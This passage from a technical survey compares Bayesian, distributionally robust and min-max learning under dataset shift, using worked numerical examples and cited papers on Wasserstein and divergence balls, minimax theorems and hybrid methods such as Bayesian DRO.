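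Using regret is a good answer to the part of the objection about noise. On the third group, A's regret is 0 and B's is 0.01, so the worst regrets are still 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, and B is still the choice. But regret also gives full weight to improbable cases. A target made up entirely of group 2 counts as much as any other, even if no hospital has ever had such a patient population.

Limiting the set addresses that problem. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) consider a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order tests more often for sick patients, so the order is informative. If testing policy can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Preparing for this unrealistic case would mean giving up useful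 information.

Thams and colleagues instead let the modeller specify which part of the process can change and by how much. Suppose doctors currently test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the log-odds of a test can change by at most 0.5 in either group. The worst testing policy in the resulting set then tests at least 71% of the sick and at most 29% of the healthy. Thams and colleagues use such sets to evaluate a finished model, but the same limits could define the set in a min-max objective.

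Setting these limits requires judgement, and making them too wide or too narrow causes problems. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, study treatment choices in which a clinician specifies how much a measurement such as cholesterol might vary. The decision rule compares treatments by their worst outcome within that range. They prove that widening the range can never raise the guaranteed outcome. If the range is too narrow, the chosen treatment will look safer than it is.

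## Where the three approaches are mathematically the same

Bayesian, distributionally robust and min-max methods sometimes select the same model from the same data. When they do, an argument about which method to use is partly about terminology. People can still disagree about the prior, the radius or the uncertainty set that led to the model.

### Wasserstein balls as penalties

Suppose a model predicts the outcome $y$ as $\theta x$, and the loss is the absolute error $|y-\theta x|$. Moving a case $(x,y)$ by one unit in the worst direction raises the loss by $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, which is the length of the vector $(-\theta,1)$. The worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ is then

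$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\theta x_i|+r\sqrt{1+\theta^2}.$$

So DRO is the same as ERM plus a penalty. With a radius of 0.1, the penalty is $0.1\times1.414=0.141$ for a slope of 1 and 0.316 for a slope of 3.

The dual formula for Wasserstein balls explains why. It subtracts $\lambda$ from a case's loss for each unit that the case moves. If $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, moving a case far enough can raise this difference without limit, so the worst case is infinite. If $\lambda$ is at least $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, moving a case never increases the difference, so the losses stay as they were. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda=\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, and the term $\lambda r$ is the penalty.

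As Wang and Wang explain, the exact equality requires a loss that is convex in the data, cases that can take any value, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance rather than its squared version. The penalty is the radius times the fastest rate at which the loss can grow. If cases can't take every value, the formula may give only an upper bound. In the earlier example, every training case is $z=1$ and the loss is $|1-\theta z|$. For $\theta=1$ and a radius of 0.5, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.5, but if cases can only lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the true worst-case loss is 0.2.

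The formula also shows why DRO didn't help in that example. The objective is $|1-\theta|+r\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$ for any radius $r$ below 1 and at $\theta=0$ for any radius above 1. The model that suited the shifted target, $\theta=2/3$, is not the unique minimizer at any radius.

The more familiar penalties appear when the distance allows inputs to move but is infinite for any change in an outcome. In the example with slope $\theta$, the penalty becomes $r|\theta|$. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) shows that in this case the radius sets the weight of the penalty, and the measure of distance between inputs sets its form. The table gives the penalty for a model with two coefficients, 3 and 4, and a radius of 0.1.

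| Distance between two inputs | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Length of the coefficient vector | 0.5 |
| Largest change in any one variable | Sum of the absolute coefficients | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes in all variables | Largest absolute coefficient | 0.4 |

The sum of absolute coefficients is the penalty in the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues say that El Ghaoui and Lebret were apparently the first to connect robustness and regularisation, in work on least-squares regression. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017), Gao, Chen and Kleywegt extend the connection for Wasserstein balls. They also point out that adding noise to the training data is approximately a form of regularisation.

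A researcher who tunes a penalty by cross-validation may be doing the same calculation as one who tunes a Wasserstein radius that way. The robust interpretation adds the guarantee that the penalised training loss is an upper bound on the loss for every target distribution in the Wasserstein ball. For neural networks, however, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show only that a penalised problem approximates the robust one.

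### Divergence balls as a penalty on variance

For the Pearson ball, the worst weighted mean was the average loss plus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that something similar holds for every divergence whose function $\phi$ is smooth near 1. If $\phi$ is scaled so that its second derivative at 1 is 2, and the radius is $\rho/n$, then for large $n$ the worst-case loss is approximately

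$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The approximation is good for small balls. The ten losses used earlier have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 2.2. For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.013, the formula (adjusted for that divergence's scale) gives 1.24, close to the exact worst case of 1.25. For a radius of 0.52, it gives 2.52, well below the exact value of 2.87.

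This penalty can make DRO select a model with a higher average loss. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\rho=3.84$ and 100 cases, the penalised losses are 0.70 and 0.62, so DRO selects the second model. With 10,000 cases, there is less doubt about which average is lower and the penalty is smaller. The penalised losses are then 0.520 and 0.530, so DRO selects the first.

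If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the DRO objective is too, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. Duchi and colleagues note that a direct variance penalty is generally not convex in $\theta$, even when the loss is. DRO is therefore a convenient way to compute something very close to a variance penalty.

The penalty for a Wasserstein ball depends on how fast the loss rises when a case changes, whereas the variance penalty depends on how much the loss differs between the cases in the sample. The same model can therefore have a small penalty of one kind and a large penalty of the other.

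### Penalties as priors

With a Dirichlet process prior, the Bayesian objective was a weighted average of the training loss and the expected loss under the prior guess $G$. Dividing it by the weight on the training loss gives

$$R(\theta,\hat P_n)+\frac{\alpha}{n}\,R(\theta,G).$$

The prior guess therefore acts as a penalty with weight $\alpha/n$. Wang and Wang start instead from a penalty $f(\theta)$ and look for a distribution $G$ such that $R(\theta,G)=f(\theta)$ for every model $\theta$. If such a $G$ exists, the penalised method is Bayesian.

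Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, which is a weight times the sum of the squared coefficients. Let $G$ be a distribution in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two variables are correlated. The expected squared error under $G$ is $1+\|\theta\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared coefficients plus a constant. With 1,000 cases and a penalty weight of 0.1, ridge regression therefore gives the same result as a Dirichlet process prior with base distribution $G$ and $\alpha=100$. The penalty has the same effect as adding 100 cases in which the inputs are useless for predicting the outcome.

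Someone sceptical about the inputs could reasonably hold this prior. But if the penalty weight stays at 0.1 when the sample grows to 10,000 cases, $\alpha$ has to grow to 1,000, and a prior held before seeing the data shouldn't become stronger because there are more data.

The lasso is harder to interpret this way. With squared error, $R(\theta,G)$ is a quadratic function of the coefficients for any $G$, while the lasso penalty is a sum of absolute values, so no single $G$ can match it. Wang and Wang call their condition "not restrictive" because they allow $G$ to depend on $\theta$. If cases lie between −1 and 1, the loss is $(z-\theta)^2$ and the penalty is $|\theta|$, their formula for a uniform density gives 0.375 when $\theta=1$ and 0.43 when $\theta=0.5$. But a belief about the data can't change with the model under consideration. Neither value is a valid density either, since a uniform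 density on this interval must equal 0.5. The claim that every regularised method is Bayesian in this sense is therefore too strong.

An older interpretation puts the prior on the coefficients instead. A normal prior leads to the ridge penalty, and a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, leads to the lasso penalty. Someone could hold either prior, since both treat large coefficients as unlikely. But the penalised estimate is the most probable value of the coefficients given the data, whereas a Bayesian would average over all values. The two estimates agree in ridge regression with normal noise but generally differ in the lasso, where the average is almost never exactly zero.

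Sometimes one trained model fits all of these descriptions. If the loss is again the absolute error, and $G$ makes the input and the outcome independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then $y-\theta x$ is normal with variance $1+\theta^2$ and its expected absolute value is $0.798\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$. With 1,000 cases, a Dirichlet process with $\alpha=125$ gives almost exactly the same penalty as a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1.

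The Bayesian and the DRO user would then train the same model but report different numbers. If the slope is 1 and the average training loss is 0.30, the DRO user reports an upper bound of 0.44 and the Bayesian reports an expected loss of 0.39. With 10,000 cases, the same prior would correspond to a radius of only 0.01, so a DRO user who kept the radius at 0.1 would train a different model.

### Worst-case rules as Bayes rules

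The minimax theorem connects worst-case and Bayesian choices more generally. In the changed running example, model A has losses of 0.10 and 0.40 on the two groups, and model B has losses of 0.30 and 0.25. If the learner has to pick one model, B has the lower worst-case loss, 0.30. Choosing A with probability 1/7 and B otherwise lowers the worst-case expected loss to 0.271, which is the expected loss on both groups.

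Now consider a Bayesian who expects group 2 to make up 4/7 of the target. Model A's expected loss is $0.10+0.30\times\tfrac47=0.271$, and model B's is $0.30-0.05\times\tfrac47=0.271$. For any smaller share A has a lower loss than this, and for any larger share B does. A share of 4/7 is therefore the least favourable prior, and the random choice between A and B is a Bayes rule for it. In general, the theorem states that

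$$\min_\delta\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{Q\sim\pi}R(\delta,Q)=\max_\pi\min_\delta\ \mathbb E_{Q\sim\pi}R(\delta,Q),$$

where $\delta$ ranges over decision rules, including random ones, and $\pi$ over priors. *Robust multi-hypothesis quantum-state discrimination under unknown common unitary perturbations* (2026) contains a short proof for finitely many possibilities. Any min-max rule is then a Bayes rule for any least favourable prior.

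Conversely, a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior is a min-max rule only if its worst-case loss is no higher than its Bayes loss. Model A on its own is also a Bayes rule when the share is 4/7, but its worst-case loss is 0.40, so it is not a min-max rule.

Mixing also matters, because there may be no equilibrium when the learner has to pick one model and nature has to pick one group. If the learner picks A, nature picks group 2, so the learner switches to B. Nature then switches to group 1, and the learner goes back to A. *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (2019) discusses estimation problems that similarly lack an equilibrium, and restores one by letting nature choose a distribution.

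With infinitely many possibilities, there may be no least favourable prior, and the theorem can fail, as *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) points out. In the earlier example of estimating a normal mean from one observation, the min-max squared error is 1. A normal prior with variance $K$ has a Bayes loss of $K/(K+1)$, which approaches 1 as $K$ grows, but no prior has a Bayes loss of exactly 1.

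When a least favourable prior exists, the theorem shows that the min-max rule behaves like a Bayes rule, but the prior may still be an odd thing to believe. Suppose we estimate a coin's probability of heads from $n$ tosses, with squared error as the loss. *Probability, Minimax Approximation and Nash-Equilibrium* (2016) gives the least favourable prior as a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\sqrt n/2$. Its mean is 0.5, and its standard deviation is 0.15 for 100 tosses and 0.05 for 10,000. A person who held this prior as a belief would become more confident that the coin is nearly fair just by planning to toss it more often.

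### Worst-case training as reweighting

By the same reasoning, if the minimax equality holds and the ball contains a least favourable distribution, the DRO model also minimises the ordinary expected loss on that distribution. *Distributionally Robust Gaussian Process Regression and Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2022) includes a two-line proof.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, consider min-max training over a finite set of distributions, such as groups, with differentiable losses. At any solution, the gradient of the average loss over some mixture of the groups is zero. If the losses are convex in $\theta$, the solution also minimises that average, so ordinary training on reweighted groups could have found it. In one of their illustrations, a linear classifier trained by ERM correctly classifies 97% of the majority group and 58% of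 the minority, while the min-max classifier gets 83% and 82%. Ordinary training with the right group weights would have produced the min-max classifier, but finding those weights requires solving the min-max problem or searching for them.

If the losses aren't convex, reweighting can fail. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two losses, essentially $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. Their maximum is smallest at $w=0$, where both losses are 0.76. But their average has a local maximum there and falls to 0.48 at $w=1$, so training on an equal mixture would move away from the min-max solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in very large networks, but say this needs more evidence.

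Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Some min-max methods subtract a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum, to allow for groups that are harder to predict. With the right constants, any model that minimises an average over the groups also solves such a min-max problem, so the word "robust" means little without further detail. If the constants in the original running example are 0.10 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2, model A has a worst result of 0 and model B, with losses of 0.20 and 0.25, has a worst result of 0.10. The min-max choice is then A, the model that ERM selected. Słowik and Bottou conclude that the important decisions are often hidden in these constants.

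### When divergence DRO returns the ERM classifier

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows an unwelcome equivalence, in which robust training over a divergence ball can produce the same classifier as ordinary training even when the ball's radius is set to cover a real shift.

The amount by which the worst reweighting raises the error rate depends only on the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%, a classifier with a lower ordinary error rate also has a lower worst-case error rate. This is why model B never overtook model A when individual cases could be reweighted within a total variation ball. The order is the same for a Pearson ball. With a radius of 0.5, A's error rate rises from 0.130 to 0.37 in the worst case, and B's rises from 0.205 to 0.49.

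In practice, people train classifiers with smoother losses, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for many of these losses. If the model class contains every possible classifier and the training distribution is known, at least one DRO solution makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution.

With limited data and a limited class of models, DRO and ERM can produce different classifiers. But for models with a single numerical output, any solution found by DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, and doesn't in general make its error rate more robust to shift.

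Their experiments with linear models on eight data sets fit this explanation. On ordinary test data, divergence DRO had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight. Under the worst reweighting of the outcome classes, its error rate was lower than ERM's on two data sets, equal on one and higher on five.

The remedy is to reweight whole groups instead of individual cases. On the "adult" data set, ERM and divergence DRO both had an error rate of 30.4% under the worst reweighting, while DRO over groups had 19.1%. The group method's ordinary error rate was 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for ERM. It was tested on the same worst case it had trained for, so the gain shows that the method works when the groups are right. The negative results also don't cover Wasserstein balls, or regression problems in which the training loss is the loss people care about.

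### What the equivalences leave open

In the original running example, a uniform prior on group 2's share and a radius of 0.4 on the group mix both lead to model B, and both calculations give a loss of 0.225. In the Bayesian calculation, this is the average loss over all possible shares, and the loss will be higher whenever group 2 makes up more than half of the target. The DRO user can instead treat 0.225 as an upper limit on the loss for every share up to one half. Someone who needs good results on average over many hospitals may want the Bayesian number, while someone who has to approve a model for one hospital may want the limit.

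Each number is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The Bayesian has to justify the uniform prior, the DRO user has to justify the radius, and someone who prepares for each group separately has to justify the list of groups. The training data can't show whether these choices are right. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without further information, such as the size or direction of the shift.

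## Methods that combine averaging with a worst case

An objective can contain both an average and a maximum. In the running example, a modeller may think that a target dominated by group 2 is unlikely but still want some protection against it. Several methods provide this partial protection, and most have a setting that moves the result gradually from the average towards the worst case.

### A weighted sum of ERM and DRO

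The simplest combination comes from Wang and colleagues in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*. They minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,R(\theta,\hat P_n)+\beta\max_{Q\in\mathcal B_r}R(\theta,Q),$$

where $\mathcal B_r$ is the ball of radius $r$ around the sample. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM and $\beta=1$ gives DRO.

The formula follows from the Dirichlet process if the modeller can say only that the prior guess $G$ lies in $\mathcal B_r$. Taking the worst $G$ in the ball produces the weighted sum, where $\beta = \alpha/(\alpha+n)$ is the weight of the prior guess in the posterior mean. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, $\beta$ shrinks as the data accumulate and the method approaches ERM. A strict Bayesian would object that this prior guess depends on the sample.

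With a radius of 0.4 on the group mix, model A's objective is $0.130+0.120\beta$ and model B's is $0.205+0.020\beta$, so the choice switches from A to B at $\beta=0.75$. DRO with a radius of $0.4\beta$ would give the same numbers. In general, the weighted sum is the worst-case loss over a smaller set, formed by moving every distribution in the ball part of the way back toward the empirical distribution. *On the Tradeoff Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* also proposes a compromise between averaging and the worst case, with one parameter for the size of the set and another for its shape.

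So in some problems, tuning $\beta$ as well as the radius $r$ has no benefit. For the absolute error in linear regression, the Wasserstein penalty was $r\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, and multiplying it by $\beta$ is the same as using a radius of $\beta r$.

The weighted sum matters more when DRO alone would give most of the data zero weight. With the ten losses used earlier, CVaR at 0.2 puts all the weight on the losses of 2 and 5. With $\beta=0.5$, those two examples get a weight of 0.30 each and the other eight get 0.05 each, so the model learns from all ten. The objective is 2.25, halfway between the mean of 1.0 and the CVaR of 3.5.

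If the training distribution $P$ lies in the ball, the worst-case loss is at least $R(\theta,P)$. It follows that

$$R(\theta,P)\le(1-\beta)R(\theta,\hat P_n)+\beta\max_{Q\in\mathcal B_r}R(\theta,Q)+(1-\beta)\big[R(\theta,P)-R(\theta,\hat P_n)\big].$$

The last term is $1-\beta$ times the amount by which the training loss is below the true loss. If that amount is 0.08 and $\beta=0.75$, the objective can be at most 0.02 below the true loss.

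Wang and colleagues also show that a suitable $\beta$ makes the minimum of the objective an unbiased estimate of $J_P$, the lowest loss achievable on the training distribution. On average, ERM's minimum is below $J_P$, and DRO's is above it if the ball is large enough. The average minimum moves continuously from ERM's value to DRO's as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so it equals $J_P$ somewhere in between. For example, if the average minimum is 0.24 for ERM and 0.39 for DRO, $J_P$ is 0.30, and the same model is best for every $\beta$, then the right $\beta$ is $0.06/0.15=0.4$.

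Finding this $\beta$ requires knowing the true value that the method is meant to estimate. The result also gives little guidance on which model to use. An unbiased estimate of $J_P$ usually understates the loss of the model that the method selects, because that loss can't be lower than $J_P$ and is usually higher.

The weighted sum becomes ERM at one end of the range of $\beta$ and DRO at the other, so with a well-tuned $\beta$ it should do at least about as well as either on new cases from the training distribution. This advantage concerns sampling error, and a target distribution that differs from the training distribution may need a different $\beta$.

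### Averaging worst cases

A Bayesian who fits a parametric formula can be wrong about the parameters or about the formula itself. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, average over the first uncertainty and take a worst case over the second. Write $P_\omega$ for the data distribution with parameters $\omega$, $\pi$ for the posterior over $\omega$, and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their objective is

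$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\omega\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P_\omega)\le\varepsilon}R(\theta,Q)\Big].$$

For one model $\theta$, the calculation has three steps:

1. Draw parameters $\omega$ from the posterior.
2. Find the worst distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P_\omega$ and record the model's loss on it.
3. Repeat for many draws and average the recorded losses.

When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the ordinary Bayesian objective. Shapiro and colleagues note that it becomes ordinary DRO if every $\omega$ has the same ambiguity set. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss in the second step is approximately the mean loss under $P_\omega$ plus $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. This penalty resembles the variance penalty for divergence DRO, but the mean and standard deviation come from the fitted formula instead of the sample.

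They also prove that when no parameter value gives the true distribution, the posterior concentrates, as the data accumulate, on the $P_\omega$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. A ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around this closest approximation contains the true distribution if $\varepsilon$ is at least that smallest divergence. The radius therefore allows for error in the parametric model itself, which an ordinary posterior does not do, however much data there is.

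### The worst case around an average

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, put the averaging inside the ambiguity set and look for a single worst distribution. They propose two sets. One is a ball around the posterior predictive distribution $\bar P=\mathbb E_{\omega\sim\pi}P_\omega$, and the other limits the average divergence from the candidates:

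$$D(Q,\bar P)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb E_{\omega\sim\pi}\,D(Q,P_\omega)\le\varepsilon.$$

A small example shows how much the order matters. Suppose a decision's daily cost is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose posterior is normal and centred at 10, and let $\varepsilon=0.125$. The table gives the expected cost under each method for different amounts of uncertainty about the mean. A Bayesian would report 10.00 in every row.

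| Posterior standard deviation of the mean | Bayesian DRO | Ball around the predictive distribution | Limit on average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 10.49 |
| 0.3 | 10.50 | 10.52 | 10.40 |
| 0.5 | 10.50 | 10.56 | 10.00 |

Bayesian DRO averages over the mean, so it adds 0.50 for doubts about the formula and nothing for doubts about the mean. The predictive distribution is wider when the mean is less certain, so a ball around that distribution allows for doubts about both the mean and the formula.

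In the last column, the reported cost falls as uncertainty grows. No single distribution can be close to every candidate when the candidates are far apart, so fewer distributions stay within the permitted divergence as the candidates spread out. At a standard deviation of 0.5, only one distribution satisfies the limit, and beyond that none does, so a user of this set has to raise $\varepsilon$ when the posterior is wide. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore gives different amounts of caution in the three methods. At any given $\varepsilon$, the ball around the predictive distribution is the most cautious, because mixing distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

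Bayesian DRO minimises an expected worst case. This is also a worst case over a single set of distributions, because an average of losses under several distributions equals the loss under their mixture. The set contains every mixture that takes one distribution from each ball. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) argues that risk-averse people want a worst case, while Bayesian DRO gives only an expected one. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since all three methods minimise a worst case and differ in the shape of the set.

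The order also affects computation. Bayesian DRO has to solve a separate worst-case problem for each draw of the parameters, each with its own penalty weight $\lambda$ on divergence. Dellaporta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their sets need only one $\lambda$ for all the draws. For the set that limits average divergence, the result covers all conjugate members of the exponential family, including the normal, exponential and Poisson distributions with suitable priors. For the ball around the predictive distribution, the result holds only if that distribution doesn't have heavy tails. When the mean and variance of a normal distribution are both unknown, for example, the usual prior gives a predictive distribution with tails so heavy that the worst-case mean is infinite for any positive $\varepsilon$.

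### Tests on inventories and portfolios

Experiments on these methods mostly concern business decisions. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand and loses money on unsold goods and missed sales. In the portfolio problem, an investor divides money between assets with uncertain returns. Researchers compare the mean and variance of the cost on new data, because a larger radius often lowers the variance but raises the mean.

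Dellaporta and colleagues found that their sets outperformed Bayesian DRO in the newsvendor problem. In the portfolio problem, their sets were comparably robust and faster to compute. These results don't show that taking a worst case around an average is generally better than averaging worst cases. Shapiro and colleagues also compared Bayesian DRO with Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein balls around the sample and with plain Bayesian averaging, and concluded that it remains an open question which framework to choose for a general problem.

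### When outliers mislead the posterior

A worst-case ball around a bad posterior may need to be very large. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* illustrates this with normally distributed data in which 20% of the points are outliers. The outliers pull the ordinary posterior towards them. The researchers measure how far the true distribution and an implausible one, whose mean is too high, are from the centre of the ambiguity set.

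| Measure of distance | True distribution | Implausible distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the candidates | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Divergence from the predictive distribution | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Robust version | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With either of the first two measures, any set large enough to contain the true distribution also contains the implausible one, so the decision-maker has to prepare for a case that won't occur. With the robust version, a set of radius 0.60 contains the true distribution but not the implausible one.

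The robust version changes the posterior and replaces the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions of limited size and roughness. If one of 100 observations moves from 0 to 1,000, the sample mean rises by 10. With a standard kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two cases on a scale from 0 to 1), the discrepancy between the original and altered samples is at most 0.014.

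To build the ambiguity set, Dellaporta and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random distribution from a Dirichlet process posterior, which mostly amounts to giving the observations random weights.
2. Find the parameters $\omega$ whose distribution $P_\omega$ has the smallest discrepancy from it.
3. Repeat many times, and mix the fitted distributions to get a predictive distribution $\tilde P$.
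4. Take all distributions within a discrepancy of $\varepsilon$ from $\tilde P$.

This posterior doesn't assume that any $P_\omega$ is correct. It describes which parameters would fit best, given what the data leave open about the true distribution. The worst-case loss over the resulting ball has a dual form:

$$\min_{c,\,g}\ \big\{c+\mathbb E_{Z\sim\tilde P}[g(Z)]+\varepsilon\|g\|\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\theta,z)\le c+g(z)\ \text{for all }z.$$

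The method searches for a fairly smooth function that lies above the loss everywhere, with a penalty for its roughness $\|g\|$. A computer can check that the function lies above the loss at only finitely many points, so the computed value is approximate.

The robust version outperformed the other Bayesian methods and DRO around the sample in the newsvendor and portfolio problems, under several kinds of misspecification. But its advantage with outliers depends on the outliers being errors. If 10% of a hospital's patients belong to group 2 and have unusual measurements, a robust posterior may treat them as contamination and give them little influence. These patients would matter most if the target contained more of them. The modeller therefore has to decide whether unusual cases are errors before using this method.

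### Degrees of aversion to ambiguity

Bariletto and Ho objected to plain Bayesian averaging because it ignores how widely the candidate distributions are spread. Their own method averages over a Dirichlet process posterior but gives more weight to distributions on which the model does badly. It uses a theory of smooth ambiguity aversion that the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005. The idea is to apply an increasing convex function to each expected loss before averaging. With an exponential function, the method is equivalent to minimising

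$$\kappa\log\mathbb E_{Q\sim\pi}\big[e^{R(\theta,Q)/\kappa}\big].$$

As $\kappa$ grows, the expression approaches the Bayesian average. As $\kappa$ falls to zero, it approaches the worst loss among the distributions that the posterior allows.

Suppose again that group 2's share of the target is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Model A's loss is then 0.130 or 0.250, and model B's is 0.205 or 0.225.

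| $\kappa$ | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (average) | 0.190 | 0.215 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.207 | 0.215 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.216 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.243 | 0.219 | B |
| Near zero (worst case) | 0.250 | 0.225 | B |

The switch happens at a $\kappa$ of about 0.06. Plain averaging couldn't distinguish certainty from uncertainty about the share, but here someone who is certain that it is 30% would choose A at any $\kappa$, because there is nothing to average over.

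The objective is equivalent to a worst case in which an opponent chooses new posterior weights to maximize the average loss minus $\kappa$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old. For model A with $\kappa=0.05$, the opponent would raise the weight of the 50% share from 0.5 to 0.92. Since these weights change smoothly with the losses, ordinary gradient methods can train the model. An exact Dirichlet process involves infinitely many random probabilities, so Bariletto and Ho replace it with finite approximations. They prove finite-sample and large-sample guarantees and apply the method to simulated and real data.

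This adds more caution when the posterior is wider. With 1,000 training cases, 100 of them from group 2, and a negligible prior weight $\alpha$, the posterior standard deviation of group 2's share is about 0.95 percentage points. Even at $\kappa=0.01$, this adds only about 0.0004 to model A's objective. B's loss at a 10% share is 0.075 higher than A's, so A remains the choice. Aversion to ambiguity therefore helps with shift only if the posterior includes uncertainty about the shift.

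### Averaging over some unknowns and maximising over others

Sometimes a modeller knows more about one part of a distribution than another. Chen and Xu (2026), in *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, use a posterior for the part that has a formula and a worst case for the part that doesn't. They assume an elliptical distribution, which means that each observation has the form

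$$\xi=\mu+r\,\Sigma^{1/2}u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre, the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the variables spread and move together, $u$ is a random direction, and $r$ is a random distance from the centre. The normal distribution is a special case. Financial returns often have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and a different distribution of $r$ can allow for these.

Let $\pi$ be the posterior over $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, $\mathcal M(\mu,\Sigma)$ the ambiguity set for the distribution of $r$, and $f(\theta,\xi)$ the cost of decision $\theta$. The objective is

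$$\min_\theta\ \rho_{(\mu,\Sigma)\sim\pi}\Big(\max_{F\in\mathcal M(\mu,\Sigma)}\mathbb E_{r\sim F,\,u}\big[f(\theta,\mu+r\,\Sigma^{1/2}u)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is a risk measure, such as the mean or the CVaR over the posterior. If $\rho$ is the mean, the objective is an average of worst cases, as in Bayesian DRO.

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data for given parameters, which here depends on the unknown distribution of $r$. Chen and Xu avoid having to specify that distribution by using only the directions from $\mu$ to the observations. In one dimension, each direction is $+1$ or $-1$, and they should roughly cancel out if $\mu$ is the centre. Suppose the observations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Two lie above the median, 3, and two below, so the directions from 3 sum to 0. The directions from the mean, 22, sum to $-3$. The method multiplies the prior weight of each candidate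 by $e^{-\eta\times|\text{sum}|}$, so with $\eta=1$ it multiplies the weight of 22 by about 0.05 and leaves the weight of 3 unchanged. Replacing 100 with a million wouldn't change the factor for 3.

Each draw of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ then gives a distance from the centre for every observation, adjusted for $\Sigma$. These distances form a sample of $r$, and the ambiguity set contains distributions that fit this sample. This helps when there are many variables, because a Wasserstein ball that must contain the distribution of 48 variables hardly shrinks as data accumulate. Since $r$ is a single number, the radius of a ball for its distribution can shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ for given $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

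Chen and Xu tested the method on portfolios with synthetic and real data and reported substantial improvements over ERM and DRO. The gain depends on the elliptical assumption, which implies that deviations of the same size in opposite directions are equally likely. If assets tend to crash together but not rise together, the assumption is false, and no distribution of $r$ in the ambiguity set can correct it. The method is also hard to apply to the running example, because a population with two separate clusters of patients isn't elliptical.

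### What the user still has to choose

Each combination leaves several decisions to the user. The prior on parameters now comes with a radius, or the radius with a weight.

| Method | What it averages over | Where the worst case enters | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The sample and one worst distribution | Distributions near the sample | Distance, radius, $\beta$ |
| Bayesian DRO | Parameters | Distributions near each candidate | Formula, prior, $\varepsilon$ |
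| Sets built from a posterior | Parameters | One set for all candidates | Formula, prior, type of set, $\varepsilon$ |
| Robust version | Fits to randomly weighted data | Distributions near the robust prediction | Formula, kernel, Dirichlet prior, $\varepsilon$ |
| Smooth aversion | Data distributions | Extra weight on high losses | Prior guess $G$, $\alpha$, $\kappa$ |
| Composite model | Centre and shape | Distribution of distances | Prior, $\eta$, set for $r$, risk measure |

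Some of these choices can greatly affect the result, and *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) examines the effect of the prior and the formula in Bayesian DRO. Held-out training data can help to choose a $\beta$ or $\varepsilon$ that protects against sampling error. $\kappa$ has no correct value that could be estimated from the data, because it expresses how much the user dislikes ambiguity.

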